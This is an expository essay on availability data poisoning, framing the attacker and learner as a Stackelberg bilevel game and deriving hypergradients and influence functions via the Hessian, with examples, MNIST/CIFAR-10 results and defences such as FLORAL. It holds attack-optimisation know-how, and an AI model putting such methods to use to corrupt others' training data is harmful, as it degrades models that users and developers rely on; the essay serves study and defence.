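# Availability data poisoning as a bilevel (Stackelberg) problem, and why Hessian-based influence methods scale poorly to deep networks

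## Availability poisoning and the mathematics of training

In data poisoning, an attacker harms a machine-learning model by planting or corrupting some of its training examples. The attacker never touches the finished model, and the damage happens during ordinary training. Availability poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning, aims to make the model perform badly overall rather than on particular inputs. The name comes from computer security, where "availability" means that legitimate users can get the service they expect. For example, a spam filter that throws away half of its users' real mail has lost availability because it is unusable, even though it is still running.

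Spam filters were among the early targets. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also describes a 2008 attack in which researchers wrote training emails labeled "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more real messages. Attackers have more opportunities now because developers collect much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*.

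Two related attacks also poison the training data but have narrower aims. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few test inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen label to any input containing a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Both are harder to notice because they usually leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. An availability attack lowers that accuracy, and NIST observes that routine monitoring will usually reveal it, although by then the developer has already paid for the training. Availability attacks are also easy to score, by the fall in accuracy on clean test data.

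### What the attacker can change, and what they know

An attacker can add new points to the training set or alter existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard adding as more realistic. A developer who scrapes the web picks up whatever strangers post there, whereas altering existing records requires breaking into the developer's database. Altering is better suited to someone who publishes photographs and wants to stop others from training on them. That person can change every image slightly before release, and researchers call the results "unlearnable examples". Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, similarly divide past work on availability attacks into studies that change a small fraction of the points a great deal and studies that change all of them slightly. They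 consider it very demanding to assume that an attacker controls most of a training set.

An attacker can change a training point's label, its input or both (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). Label flipping, which changes only labels, is the crudest attack, and it remains the usual way to study overall degradation, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026). NIST warns that label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of samples. A clean-label attack changes only inputs, so it suits cases where the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it malicious or benign.

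The natural measure of the attacker's strength is the poisoning budget ε, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points. The poisoned share of the final training set is slightly smaller,

λ = ε / (1 + ε),

because the added points also enlarge the total. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, the clean training set held 42,000 images. A budget of 3% therefore meant 1,260 poisoned images and a share of about 2.9%. At small budgets the two numbers barely differ, but at ε = 100% the share is only one half, and no amount of adding can bring it to 1. Only an attacker who alters the whole training set reaches λ = 1. The letter ε also has a rival use in this literature. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) it limits how far the attacker may move each coordinate of an image, and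 the number of altered images is a separate matter.

What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. An attacker might know the training data, the type of model, the training procedure and the test data on which the developer will judge the result. Lu and colleagues say that an attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge. They work mainly with a weaker "training-only" attacker, who knows everything except the test data and so sets aside some clean examples, the validation set, to estimate how much harm the attack will do. An attacker who knows only the training data can flip labels but cannot predict how a particular model will respond. Security researchers describe the same range as white-box (full knowledge), gray-box (partial knowledge) and black-box (almost none). Gray-box attackers often build a stand-in model, craft the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works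 on the real one.

Most of the attacks in the following sections assume training-only or greater knowledge. This favors the attacker, but it is useful because if an attack fails with full access to the model and the training procedure, a real attacker with less access is unlikely to do better with the same method. A success under these conditions is only weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

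### Training as minimisation

To do better than flipping labels at random, an attacker has to work out mathematically how the trained model depends on the poisoned points.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Collect them in a vector w with p entries. For a training point z, which consists of an input and its correct label, a loss function ℓ(z, w) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on that point. Training looks for the w that makes the average loss over the n training points,

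L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, w) + ℓ(z₂, w) + … + ℓ(zₙ, w)],

as small as possible. An attacker who adds points adds terms to this sum, and that is the whole of their influence. Everything else about the outcome belongs to the learner, who minimises the enlarged sum without knowing which terms are hostile. (In the language of game theory, the attacker leads and the learner follows.)

The learner minimises a loss and not the error rate itself because the error rate changes in jumps as predictions flip from right to wrong, and a loss changes smoothly. Smoothness gives the learner a gradient, written ∇L(w): the vector of the p slopes of L, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes repeated steps the other way,

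w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where the step size η is a small positive number. In practice the learner estimates each gradient from a random batch of data and passes over the whole set many times; one pass is an epoch. If the process settles at a minimum w*, the ground there is level in every direction and ∇L(w*) = 0. The attacker's calculation starts from that equation.

### Curvature, in two parameters and in millions

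The gradient gives the slope at a point but not how the slope changes nearby. For that one needs the Hessian H, a table with p rows and p columns whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to the parameters wᵢ and wⱼ. For a small step d away from w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ d·Hd.

At a minimum the middle term vanishes, so the Hessian alone describes the shape of the loss nearby. The Hessian has p perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss curves sharply upwards where the eigenvalue is large and positive, hardly curves where it is near zero, and curves downwards where it is negative.

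Take a loss with two parameters, a and b:

L(a, b) = ½ (100a² + b²).

This is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at (0, 0). The Hessian has eigenvalue 100 along a and 1 along b, so its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 100. Gradient descent is slow in such a valley because the steep direction limits the step size. Any step size above 0.02 makes the a coordinate overshoot by more each time, and the run diverges. A step size of 0.01 brings a to zero in a single step but shrinks b by only 1% per step, so b needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

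The flat direction is also the one in which the minimum is easiest to move. Adding a small tilt c·a to the loss shifts the lowest point by c/100, while the same tilt along b shifts it by c, a hundred times as far. In general, the shift is minus the inverse of the Hessian multiplied by the tilt. A poisoned training point is roughly such a tilt, so the attacker must divide by curvatures to predict its effect, and the smallest curvatures affect the answer most.

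A loss is convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any w. The surface is then a single bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom, and every local minimum is a global minimum. If the curvature is strictly positive everywhere, there is at most one minimum, and learners that start at different points all reach the same w*. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can, both have convex losses. Learners often add a penalty on large parameters. A penalty of ½μ‖w‖², where μ is a small positive constant, raises every eigenvalue by μ and so removes the flat directions.

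Neural networks have non-convex losses, and two parameters are enough to see the difference. Consider a network with two layers of one weight each, which multiplies its input first by u and then by v. Train it on a single example, input 1 and correct output 1, with the loss

L(u, v) = ½ (uv − 1)².

At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero, but the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the point is a saddle, a minimum in one direction and a maximum in the other. The true minima are the points where uv = 1, which form two curves. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at (1, 1) and 4.25 and 0 at (2, ½), although the network computes the same function at both points. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to moving along the curve, where one weight grows and the other shrinks without changing the output. Because of it, the Hessian has no inverse and its condition number is infinite. Which minimum the learner reaches depends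 on where training started.

Real networks have this problem in a very large number of directions. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace it to the same freedom to rescale one layer against the next, together with related transformations that mix the units of a layer. They trained a three-layer network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared it with a copy without the nonlinear steps between layers. In the copy, moving the parameters along 383,232 of the 410,880 directions leaves the network's predictions unchanged for every input. The nonlinear steps give most of these directions only slight curvature, so the original network's Hessian has many eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger ones.

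Negative eigenvalues also occur in practice. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) examined VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, and found many eigenvalues at zero, as expected when parameters outnumber the 50,000 training images by more than 500 to one. It also found negative eigenvalues after hundreds of epochs of training with a carefully tuned step size, so by that measure the network had not reached a minimum. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) found that networks with very large outlying eigenvalues train slowly, as the narrow valley would suggest. An exact calculation relies on a vanishing gradient and an invertible Hessian, which are safe assumptions for a suitably penalised convex model but doubtful for a deep network.

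### Why deep networks looked safe

Early optimised availability attacks required an exact solution of the learner's training problem, as Goldblum and colleagues note, which could be found for classical models. The attacks worked against support vector machines and logistic regression, but for years they did very little against deep networks. When Lu and colleagues flipped labels on MNIST at a budget of 3%, logistic regression lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy and a small convolutional network lost 0.01. More elaborate attacks from the earlier literature lowered the networks' accuracy by less than half a point. Some of the earlier successes had also come from very small experiments, with as few as 100 training images. The two attacks that the group tested at different scales grew weaker as the training set grew, even at a constant budget. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues still thought it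 unclear whether such attacks could significantly subvert deep networks in practical settings.

This record may mean that deep networks really do resist small amounts of bad data. It may also mean that the attackers were solving their problem badly, because the calculation that works for a convex model takes too much computation or is too unreliable for a network. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) raised much the same question in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their results show that poor optimisation was at least part of the reason. On ResNet-18, a widely used image network, a new attack reduced accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for an existing attack with the same 3% budget.

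Attack experiments alone cannot show how robust a model is, because each one gives only a lower bound on the harm that a given poisoning budget can do. If the measured harm is small, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Telling these apart requires either understanding what the attacker must compute and where that computation fails in a deep network, or proving an upper bound on the damage that any attack can do within the budget.

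## The attacker as leader and the learner as follower

Because the learner trains on whatever the attacker has planted, the attacker's optimisation problem contains the learner's. Write D for the clean training set, P for the poisoned points, V for the attacker's validation set, and L(S, w) for the average loss over a set of points S of a model with parameters w. In the form that Lu and colleagues use, the attacker must

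maximise L(V, w*) over P, where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w) over w,

and the size of P is ε times the size of D.

This is a bilevel problem, in which the attacker solves the outer problem and the learner solves the inner one. To score a candidate P exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it. P affects the validation loss only through w*. If the attacker holds w fixed and slightly changes a poisoned point, L(V, w) doesn't change, so a useful gradient has to account for how retraining moves w*. Bilevel problems are also NP-hard in general (Pujara and Sinha, 2025, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*).

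A simple example of this structure is a learner that fits one number w to a list of numbers z with loss ½(w − z)², so training returns their average, w*. The clean training points and the validation points both have average 0 and variance 1. The attacker may add 3% more points, anywhere between −10 and 10. If the attacker puts them all at 10, they make up 2.9% of the enlarged set and move w* from 0 to 0.29, which raises the validation loss from 0.500 to 0.542. Putting them all at −10 raises the loss by the same amount, and every other allowed placement raises it less.

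### From market leaders to spam filters

The terms "leader" and "follower" come from economics. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival sees that choice before setting its own. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output and production costs nothing. If the two firms choose simultaneously, each produces about 33 units and earns about 1,111. A firm that commits first produces 50, knowing that the rival's best reply is then 25, and earns 1,250.

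The simultaneous outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own output while the other's stays fixed. The leader's 50 units do not meet this condition, because if the rival's output were fixed at 25, the leader would do better to cut back to 37.5. The leader stays at 50 because the rival would respond to a cut by producing more. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower responds optimally to the leader's actual choice, and the leader chooses optimally given how the follower would respond to each alternative.

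In poisoning, a Nash equilibrium can be very different from a Stackelberg equilibrium. The Nash test holds the model fixed while the attacker reconsiders the data, but every P then gives the same validation loss, so the attacker has no reason to change P. Any poisoned set, even one made of harmless points, therefore passes the test when paired with the model trained on it. In the averaging example, an attacker who puts every added point at 0 is in a Nash equilibrium with a learner who answers w = 0. The attacker can do damage only by moving first and correctly predicting the learner's reply, and in the two Stackelberg equilibria it puts every added point at 10 or every added point at −10.

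Game-theoretic work on hostile data began with spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave the filter and the spammer separate costs and gains. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains when the filter lets the message through. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in a special case but considered computing one intractable in general, because the number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of message features. They instead analysed a single move by each player. The filter trains on unaltered mail, the spammer finds the lowest-cost edits that get past it, and the filter adapts to those edits. This spammer changes incoming messages but not the training set, so the attack is evasion rather than poisoning. A 2008 poster from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, framed the contest as a Stackelberg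 game on the grounds that people usually modify a classifier after seeing what the adversary has done.

According to Lu and colleagues, Liu and Chawla applied the Stackelberg game to training data in 2009. Their adversary perturbed the whole training set of a linear classifier, and they searched for its best move with a genetic algorithm. A year later, *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) kept the leader and follower, assumed convex losses and solved for a Nash equilibrium. This works because the paper simplified the game so that the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and in such games, under suitable convexity, the order of play doesn't matter. The 2022 formulation instead lets the attacker add only a small number of points, and it uses gradients, which suit neural networks better than genetic search.

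### Whose loss the attacker maximises

In the bilevel formula the players care about different data. The learner wants a low loss on D ∪ P, and the attacker wants a high loss on V and is indifferent to how well the model fits the poison. The game is therefore not zero-sum, since one player's gain need not be the other's loss. It becomes zero-sum if the attacker adopts the learner's own training loss as the thing to maximise:

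maximise over P the minimum over w of L(D ∪ P, w).

This problem is much easier to solve. P now appears directly in the objective, and because the gradient with respect to w is zero at w*, a small shift in w* leaves the training loss unchanged to first order. The attacker can therefore ignore the learner's response and still get the right gradient. For a support vector machine, Lu and colleagues explain, the attacker can also swap the maximum and the minimum because the problem is convex, which reduces the task to finding points on which the current model has a high loss.

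A high training loss may come entirely from the poisoned points, with no change in the model's behaviour on other data. With the averaging learner, an attacker who maximises the training loss puts half of the added points at 10 and half at −10, which brings that loss to 1.94, compared with 1.90 when all of them are at 10. But the two halves cancel, so w* stays at 0 and the validation loss stays at 0.500.

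Lu and colleagues tested the alternatives on MNIST with a budget of 3%. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, so a negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Model | Attacker leads, non-zero-sum | Defender leads | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.06 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 | −0.42 |

The zero-sum attack was ineffective, and the convolutional network scored slightly higher under it, at 99.55% instead of 99.13%. I would not generalize from the last column to every zero-sum attack, though.

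An older zero-sum method, the min-max attack, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points in the same group's experiments, nearly as much as the best attack. A linear model may be unable to fit hard points without shifting its boundary for all the data, whereas a network can bend its boundary around them. The evidence that zero-sum attacks work poorly on networks is consistent but limited, and the min-max figures for the two networks match the zero-sum column to the second decimal, so they may not be independent measurements.

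### Who moves first

The defender can also lead. Lu and colleagues regard both orders as realistic, depending on whether the defender knows that poisoning is a risk. In a zero-sum game, an attacker never gains by moving first, because the second player sees the first player's choice. Formally, the maximum over P of the minimum over w cannot exceed the minimum over w of the maximum over P. When the players have different losses, committing first can help, as it does for the leading firm in Stackelberg's model.

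In the MNIST tests, poison that the attacker computed as leader did more harm than poison it computed as follower on all three models, and more than twice as much on the convolutional network (1.11 points against 0.47). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if its defender acts one step ahead, but their tests don't show how a defender who had committed to a model in advance would have fared. In every test they trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, so the comparison shows only which order of calculation produces stronger poison.

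*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) makes the model the leader and the attacker the follower. Its defence, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine against a simulated attacker who flips labels. Each training point has a weight aᵢ, and only the points with nonzero weight, the support vectors, affect the decision boundary. The attacker responds to the model by flipping the labels of the k points with the largest weights.

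In each round of training, the algorithm ranks the points by weight, flips the labels of k points chosen at random from the top B, and moves the model one gradient step towards a better fit to the relabelled data. It then adjusts the weights to satisfy the machine's constraints. Finding the follower's best response requires only sorting the points, so this game takes far less computation than the attacker's, where every response requires a training run.

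Bal and colleagues considered a zero-sum version and rejected it. The usual loss for a support vector machine is an upper bound on its error rate, so raising the loss need not raise the error rate. A zero-sum attacker would also flip the labels of the points farthest from the boundary, where the loss is largest. Those flips are easy to spot, and a defence trained on them would not protect the support vectors.

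Bal and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that if training starts close enough to it and takes small enough steps, the model stays close and converges to it. In their experiments, FLORAL kept higher accuracy than the alternatives as the attacker's budget grew, including on film reviews where flipped labels badly damaged RoBERTa, a language model. The imaginary attacker maximises the total weight as a stand-in for harm, so the stability proof does not bound the damage from an attacker with another goal, though they also tested FLORAL against label-flipping attacks from earlier work.

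### When several models fit equally well

So far w* has meant a single model. This is accurate if the loss is convex and includes a penalty on large parameters. Otherwise the training loss may have many minimisers, and the bilevel formula does not specify which one the attacker will face. Sometimes this makes no difference. The two-weight network of the previous section has a curve of minima, but they all compute the same function and so have the same validation loss.

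Other ties matter a great deal. Consider a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example. Training then places no constraint on w₂, although the validation loss will depend on it if x₂ varies there. An attacker can handle this in two standard ways. Let M(P) be the set of all models that minimise the training loss. The optimistic attacker assumes that the learner will pick the member of M(P) that suits the attacker best, and solves

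maximise over P the maximum of L(V, w) over w in M(P).

The pessimistic attacker plans for the least harmful member:

maximise over P the minimum of L(V, w) over w in M(P).

An optimistic estimate can greatly overstate the harm an attack does. In the example, it lets w₂ take any value, while gradient descent that starts from w₂ = 0 leaves it at 0 because the loss has no slope in that direction. A pessimistic estimate is the harm the attacker can count on from any learner who reaches a minimum. Real training procedures follow neither convention. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) calls the two conventions extremes and mentions recent work that minimises a weighted mixture of them.

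According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), game theorists more often use the pessimistic form, while optimisation specialists prefer the optimistic one because it is simpler to handle. Pujara and Sinha explain that the pessimistic form is harder because it effectively adds a third level, in which the leader must also work out which of the follower's best responses would be worst.

The pessimistic version of the problem may have no solution. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) contains a small example from 1987 in which the leader picks x between −1 and 1 to minimise x² + y², and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower chooses y = 1 if x is positive and y = 0 if x is negative, while at x = 0 every y is equally good. An optimistic leader picks x = 0 and expects y = 0, for a total of 0. A pessimistic leader expects y = 1 there,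 for a total of 1, and so prefers a slightly negative x, which forces y = 0. Picking x = −0.01 gives a total of 0.0001, but x = −0.001 gives a smaller one, and some x closer to 0 is always better. The total approaches 0 as x rises towards 0, then jumps to 1 at x = 0. Stein and Zemkoho identify such jumps as a main challenge in solving pessimistic problems.

The bilevel formulation requires a global minimum of the training loss, but a neural network's training may stop at a local minimum or at a point that is not a minimum. According to *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems*, admitting such points at the lower level generally changes the solution of the whole problem. An attack that is optimal for the bilevel problem may therefore not be optimal against the network that is actually trained.

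### When no clean data remain

Someone who publishes an entire dataset can play a version of the game that removes the clean data altogether. The publisher adds a small perturbation σᵢ to each image xᵢ, leaves its label yᵢ alone, and must

maximise L(V, w*) over σ₁, …, σₙ, where w* minimises L(P, w) over w and P = {(xᵢ + σᵢ, yᵢ)},

with no coordinate of any σᵢ larger than a radius r. These are the unlearnable examples of the previous section, and D has disappeared from the learner's problem.

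Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium. They assume that the loss functions are continuous and that the learner's parameters lie in a closed, bounded region, such as a box in which each parameter stays between −E and E. They also let the learner return any model whose training loss is less than η above the minimum. The attacker pessimistically plans for the least harmful of these models.

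The slack is realistic, since training rarely finds an exact minimum, and it also removes the jump that left the 1987 example without a best choice. Suppose the follower in that example has a slack of η = 0.01. When x is just below zero, y = 1 is within the slack of the follower's optimum, so the leader can no longer rely on y = 0. The leader's safest choice is now x = −0.1, where y can come close to 0.1 but no higher, and the worst-case total is 0.02, so a best choice exists again. The proof by Liu and colleagues works in the same way. With slack, the set of acceptable models cannot suddenly lose members under a tiny change in the data, so the attacker's worst-case objective value near any choice cannot be much below its value at that choice. A function with this property always reaches its minimum on a closed, bounded set.

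The theorem guarantees that a best attack exists, but it doesn't show how to find one or how much damage it does. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues run solves a slightly different game, because it minimises the attacker's objective over the perturbations and the model together. This is the optimistic convention, while the theorem concerns the pessimistic one. With a perturbation radius of 8/255 of the brightness range, the attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 92.36% to 13.25%, where guessing would give 10%. Adversarial training, in which the learner trains on deliberately perturbed copies of the images, restored accuracy to 76.96%.

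Including some clean data is a much simpler countermeasure. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, an earlier method that perturbs images to make them easier to fit, so that the network learns to predict the label from the noise. ResNet-18's accuracy was 94.95% with no perturbed images, 91.90% when 60% of the training images were perturbed, 86.85% at 80%, and 19.93% at 100%. A version of their own attack gave similar results, with 85.77% at 80% and 16.65% at 100%. For both attacks, most of the loss in accuracy came from perturbing the last fifth of the images.

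The learner's objective explains the cliff. If a share λ of the training set is perturbed and C is the part left clean, the training loss is

λ L(P, w) + (1 − λ) L(C, w).

At λ = 1 the second term vanishes, so the network can make the first term small by relying on the noise, and errors on clean images do not add to the loss. At λ = 0.8 the second term has only a fifth of the weight, but a large network can make both terms small. To fit the clean images it has to use something other than the noise, which in practice includes what the objects look like. The same reasoning shows why the zero-sum shortcut is safe for unlearnable examples, where the whole set is perturbed, and risky elsewhere. If part of the set is clean, the learner can fit that part well while the loss is concentrated on the poison.

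A scraper who mixes protected images with unprotected ones from elsewhere can still train a good classifier, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to keep photographs out of other people's models. Liu and colleagues address part of the problem with a generator, a network that perturbs new images as they arrive without repeating the optimisation. When they trained it on 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images and applied it to all of them, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the results fell to about 20%. The generator helps a publisher whose collection grows, but it doesn't affect clean images that someone else releases.

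The noise is also nearly useless to an attacker who can only add points. Lu and colleagues added perturbed images from the error-minimising method to clean CIFAR-10 data at a budget of 3%. This lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for flipped labels and 5.54 for their attack on the full bilevel problem. Because so much clean data limits how much the model changes, the attacker needs to know how far and in which direction each added point will move w*.

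## How a poisoned point changes the trained model

An attacker could learn how a poisoned point moves w* by retraining the model after every small change to the point, but each trial would require a full training run. Implicit differentiation gives the same information from a single trained model. It uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at w* to find how w* changes with the poisoned point, without an explicit formula for w*.

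### The hypergradient, step by step

Let x be the part of one poisoned point that the attacker can change, such as the pixels of an image. Let F(x, w) be the learner's training loss L(D ∪ P, w) with all other points fixed, and let w*(x) be the model that minimises it. The attacker's objective is A(x) = L(V, w*(x)), and its derivative with respect to x is the hypergradient.

Because x affects the validation loss only through w*, the direct derivative is zero and the chain rule gives

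dA/dx = (dw*/dx)ᵀ g, where g = ∇L(V, w*).

The vector g is the validation gradient, with one slope per parameter, and the attacker can compute it in the same way as a training gradient. The other factor, dw*/dx, is a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each coordinate of x. Each entry is how far one parameter of the trained model moves per unit of change in one coordinate. (The symbol ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns.) A few models can have a nonzero direct derivative, according to Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. A kernelised support vector machine, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored training points, which may include a poisoned point.

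There is usually no formula for w*, but the gradient condition holds for every x:

∇F(x, w*(x)) = 0,

where ∇ still means the slopes with respect to w. If x changes a little, w* moves by just enough to keep the gradient at zero, so the total derivative of the left side is zero too. Since x appears there twice, once directly and once inside w*, that derivative has two terms:

B + H (dw*/dx) = 0.

H is the Hessian of F. B is the mixed second derivative, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of F with respect to wᵢ and xⱼ. If H has an inverse, then

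dw*/dx = −H⁻¹B,

and the chain rule turns this into the hypergradient:

dA/dx = −Bᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Muñoz-González and colleagues derive the formula by these steps. Lu and colleagues call the same expression the total derivative and use it in their attack on neural networks. The result is the same whether the training loss is a sum or an average, because B and H scale by the same factor, which cancels.

The first derivative of w* depends on second derivatives of the loss because w* is a point where the loss's first derivative is zero. To find how far this point moves, the attacker needs B, the rate at which the slope at the old minimum changes with the data, and H, the rate at which the slope changes with w. Dividing B by H gives the distance the minimum moves per unit change in the data, and the minus sign appears because the learner moves against the new slope. The same rule gave the shift of the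 minimum in the tilted valley.

### An example with one parameter

Consider a model that predicts wx from an input x. The clean training points, written as (input, label), are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which w = 1 fits perfectly. The attacker adds the point (1, y) and may choose its label y. The validation set is the single point (1, 1). With a squared loss, halved and summed, the learner minimises

F(y, w) = ½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)² + ½(w − y)².

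The slope with respect to w is 6w − 5 − y, which is zero at w* = (5 + y)/6. Here w* has a formula, so we can check the hypergradient.

Suppose that y starts at 0, which makes w* equal to 5/6. The Hessian is 6. The mixed derivative is −1, because raising y by one unit lowers the slope by one. The validation loss is ½(w − 1)², so the validation gradient is 5/6 − 1 = −1/6. Therefore

dA/dy = −(−1) · (1/6) · (−1/6) = −1/36.

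The negative sign tells the attacker to lower y. The exact validation loss is (1 − y)²/72, and its derivative at y = 0 is also −1/36. For larger moves, the straight line through the starting point falls behind the truth:

| Poisoned label y | Trained w* | Validation loss | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| −0.1 | 0.817 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
| −1 | 0.667 | 0.0556 | 0.0417 |
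| −5 | 0.000 | 0.5000 | 0.1528 |

The derivative predicts the new w* exactly in every row because w* is a linear function of y. All of the error comes from the validation loss, which curves upwards as the model gets worse. The error grows with the square of the step, so a step of 0.1 produces a hundredth of the error of a step of 1.

The attacker can also move the poisoned point's input. At input 1 and label 0, the mixed derivative with respect to the input is 5/3, which gives a hypergradient of 5/108, or about 0.046. A small change to the input therefore does more harm than an equally small change to the label, for which the hypergradient has magnitude 0.028. Moving the input also changes the Hessian, which is 5 plus the square of the poisoned input, so w* does not change linearly with the input.

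An attacker who starts from a harmless point can get stuck. At y = 1 the poisoned point agrees with the clean ones and the model fits the validation point perfectly, so g is zero. This makes the hypergradient zero too, even though moving y in either direction would do damage. Attackers often start from training points with wrong labels, which avoids this problem in the example. Muñoz-González and colleagues copy training points and change their labels before optimising the inputs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) starts its "influence attack" from random label flips.

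### When the formula holds

The implicit function theorem gives the conditions under which the derivation is valid. *Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) applies it to bilevel problems. Suppose the gradient of F is exactly zero at w* and varies smoothly with both x and w, and the Hessian at w* is invertible. Then for every x near the starting value there is exactly one stationary point near w*, it moves smoothly as x changes, and its derivative is −H⁻¹B. If w* is a minimum, the nearby stationary points on this path are minima too. The theorem is local, so if the loss has several minima, each has its own path and its own derivative.

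Zucchet and Sacramento use the loss w⁴ − xw² to show what can happen when the Hessian has no inverse. When x is negative, the only minimum is at w = 0. When x is positive, there are two minima, at plus and minus √(x/2), and w = 0 is a local maximum. At x = 0 the second derivative is zero and one path of stationary points splits into three, so the minimum has no single rate of change there. On the upper branch, the derivative given by the formula grows as x falls toward zero, from 2.5 at x = 0.02 to 25 at x = 0.0002.

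The formula also requires training to converge. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that learners always stop at finite accuracy, and that the hypergradient may be too imprecise if they stop early. If the gradient of the training loss is not yet zero, further training would change the model's parameters even on unchanged data, and −H⁻¹B has no term for that change.

The standard support vector machine's loss is not smooth because it has a kink. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained one to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated how removing single training points would change the loss on a test image. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the estimates were considerably too large. The loss is a straight line on either side of the kink, so its second derivative there is zero and carries no information about how close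 a point lies to the kink. They then replaced the kink with a tight curve, for the influence calculation only, and the new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes measured by retraining.

The last condition is that the change be small. A single poisoned point in a large training set has little weight, but many that move together may change the model a lot. The hypergradient adds up their separate effects and ignores how they interact. An attacker can limit the error by taking short steps and recomputing the derivative after each one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate the conditions on the minimum and the Hessian.

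### The same derivative in statistics

Statisticians studied this derivative decades earlier because they wanted to know how much a bad measurement could distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the influence curve, now usually called the influence function, as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let T(G) be the estimate obtained from a data distribution G, and let δ_z be a distribution that puts all its weight on the point z. The influence of z is

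IF(z) = the limit, as ε falls to 0, of [T((1 − ε)G + ε δ_z) − T(G)] / ε.

Here ε is the contaminated share of the data. It corresponds to λ in the poisoning problem, not to the poisoning budget. The influence function is the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination.

For the learner that returns the average of its data, the influence of z is z − w*. When the clean average is 0, a point at 10 has influence 10, and if such points make up 2.9% of the data, they shift the average by 0.29, as in the earlier example. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) defines the "gross error sensitivity" of an estimator as the largest influence any single point can have. The average has infinite sensitivity, so the damage in the example was limited only by the rule that kept the attacker's points between −10 and 10. The median's sensitivity is finite. If the clean data followed a normal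 distribution, the same poison would move the median by only about 0.04.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to the attention of deep-learning researchers. They add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one training point, so that the learner minimises L(w) + ε ℓ(z, w), and the trained parameters then change at the rate

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*).

Hampel's version also takes weight away from the rest of the data. This has no first-order effect, because the average gradient of the original data is already zero at w*, as the derivation in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) shows. With n training points and an averaged loss, setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of removing a point, and setting it to 1/n estimates the effect of adding one. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes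 the trained parameters as a function of the weight, called a "response function". The influence function approximates this function by its tangent line.

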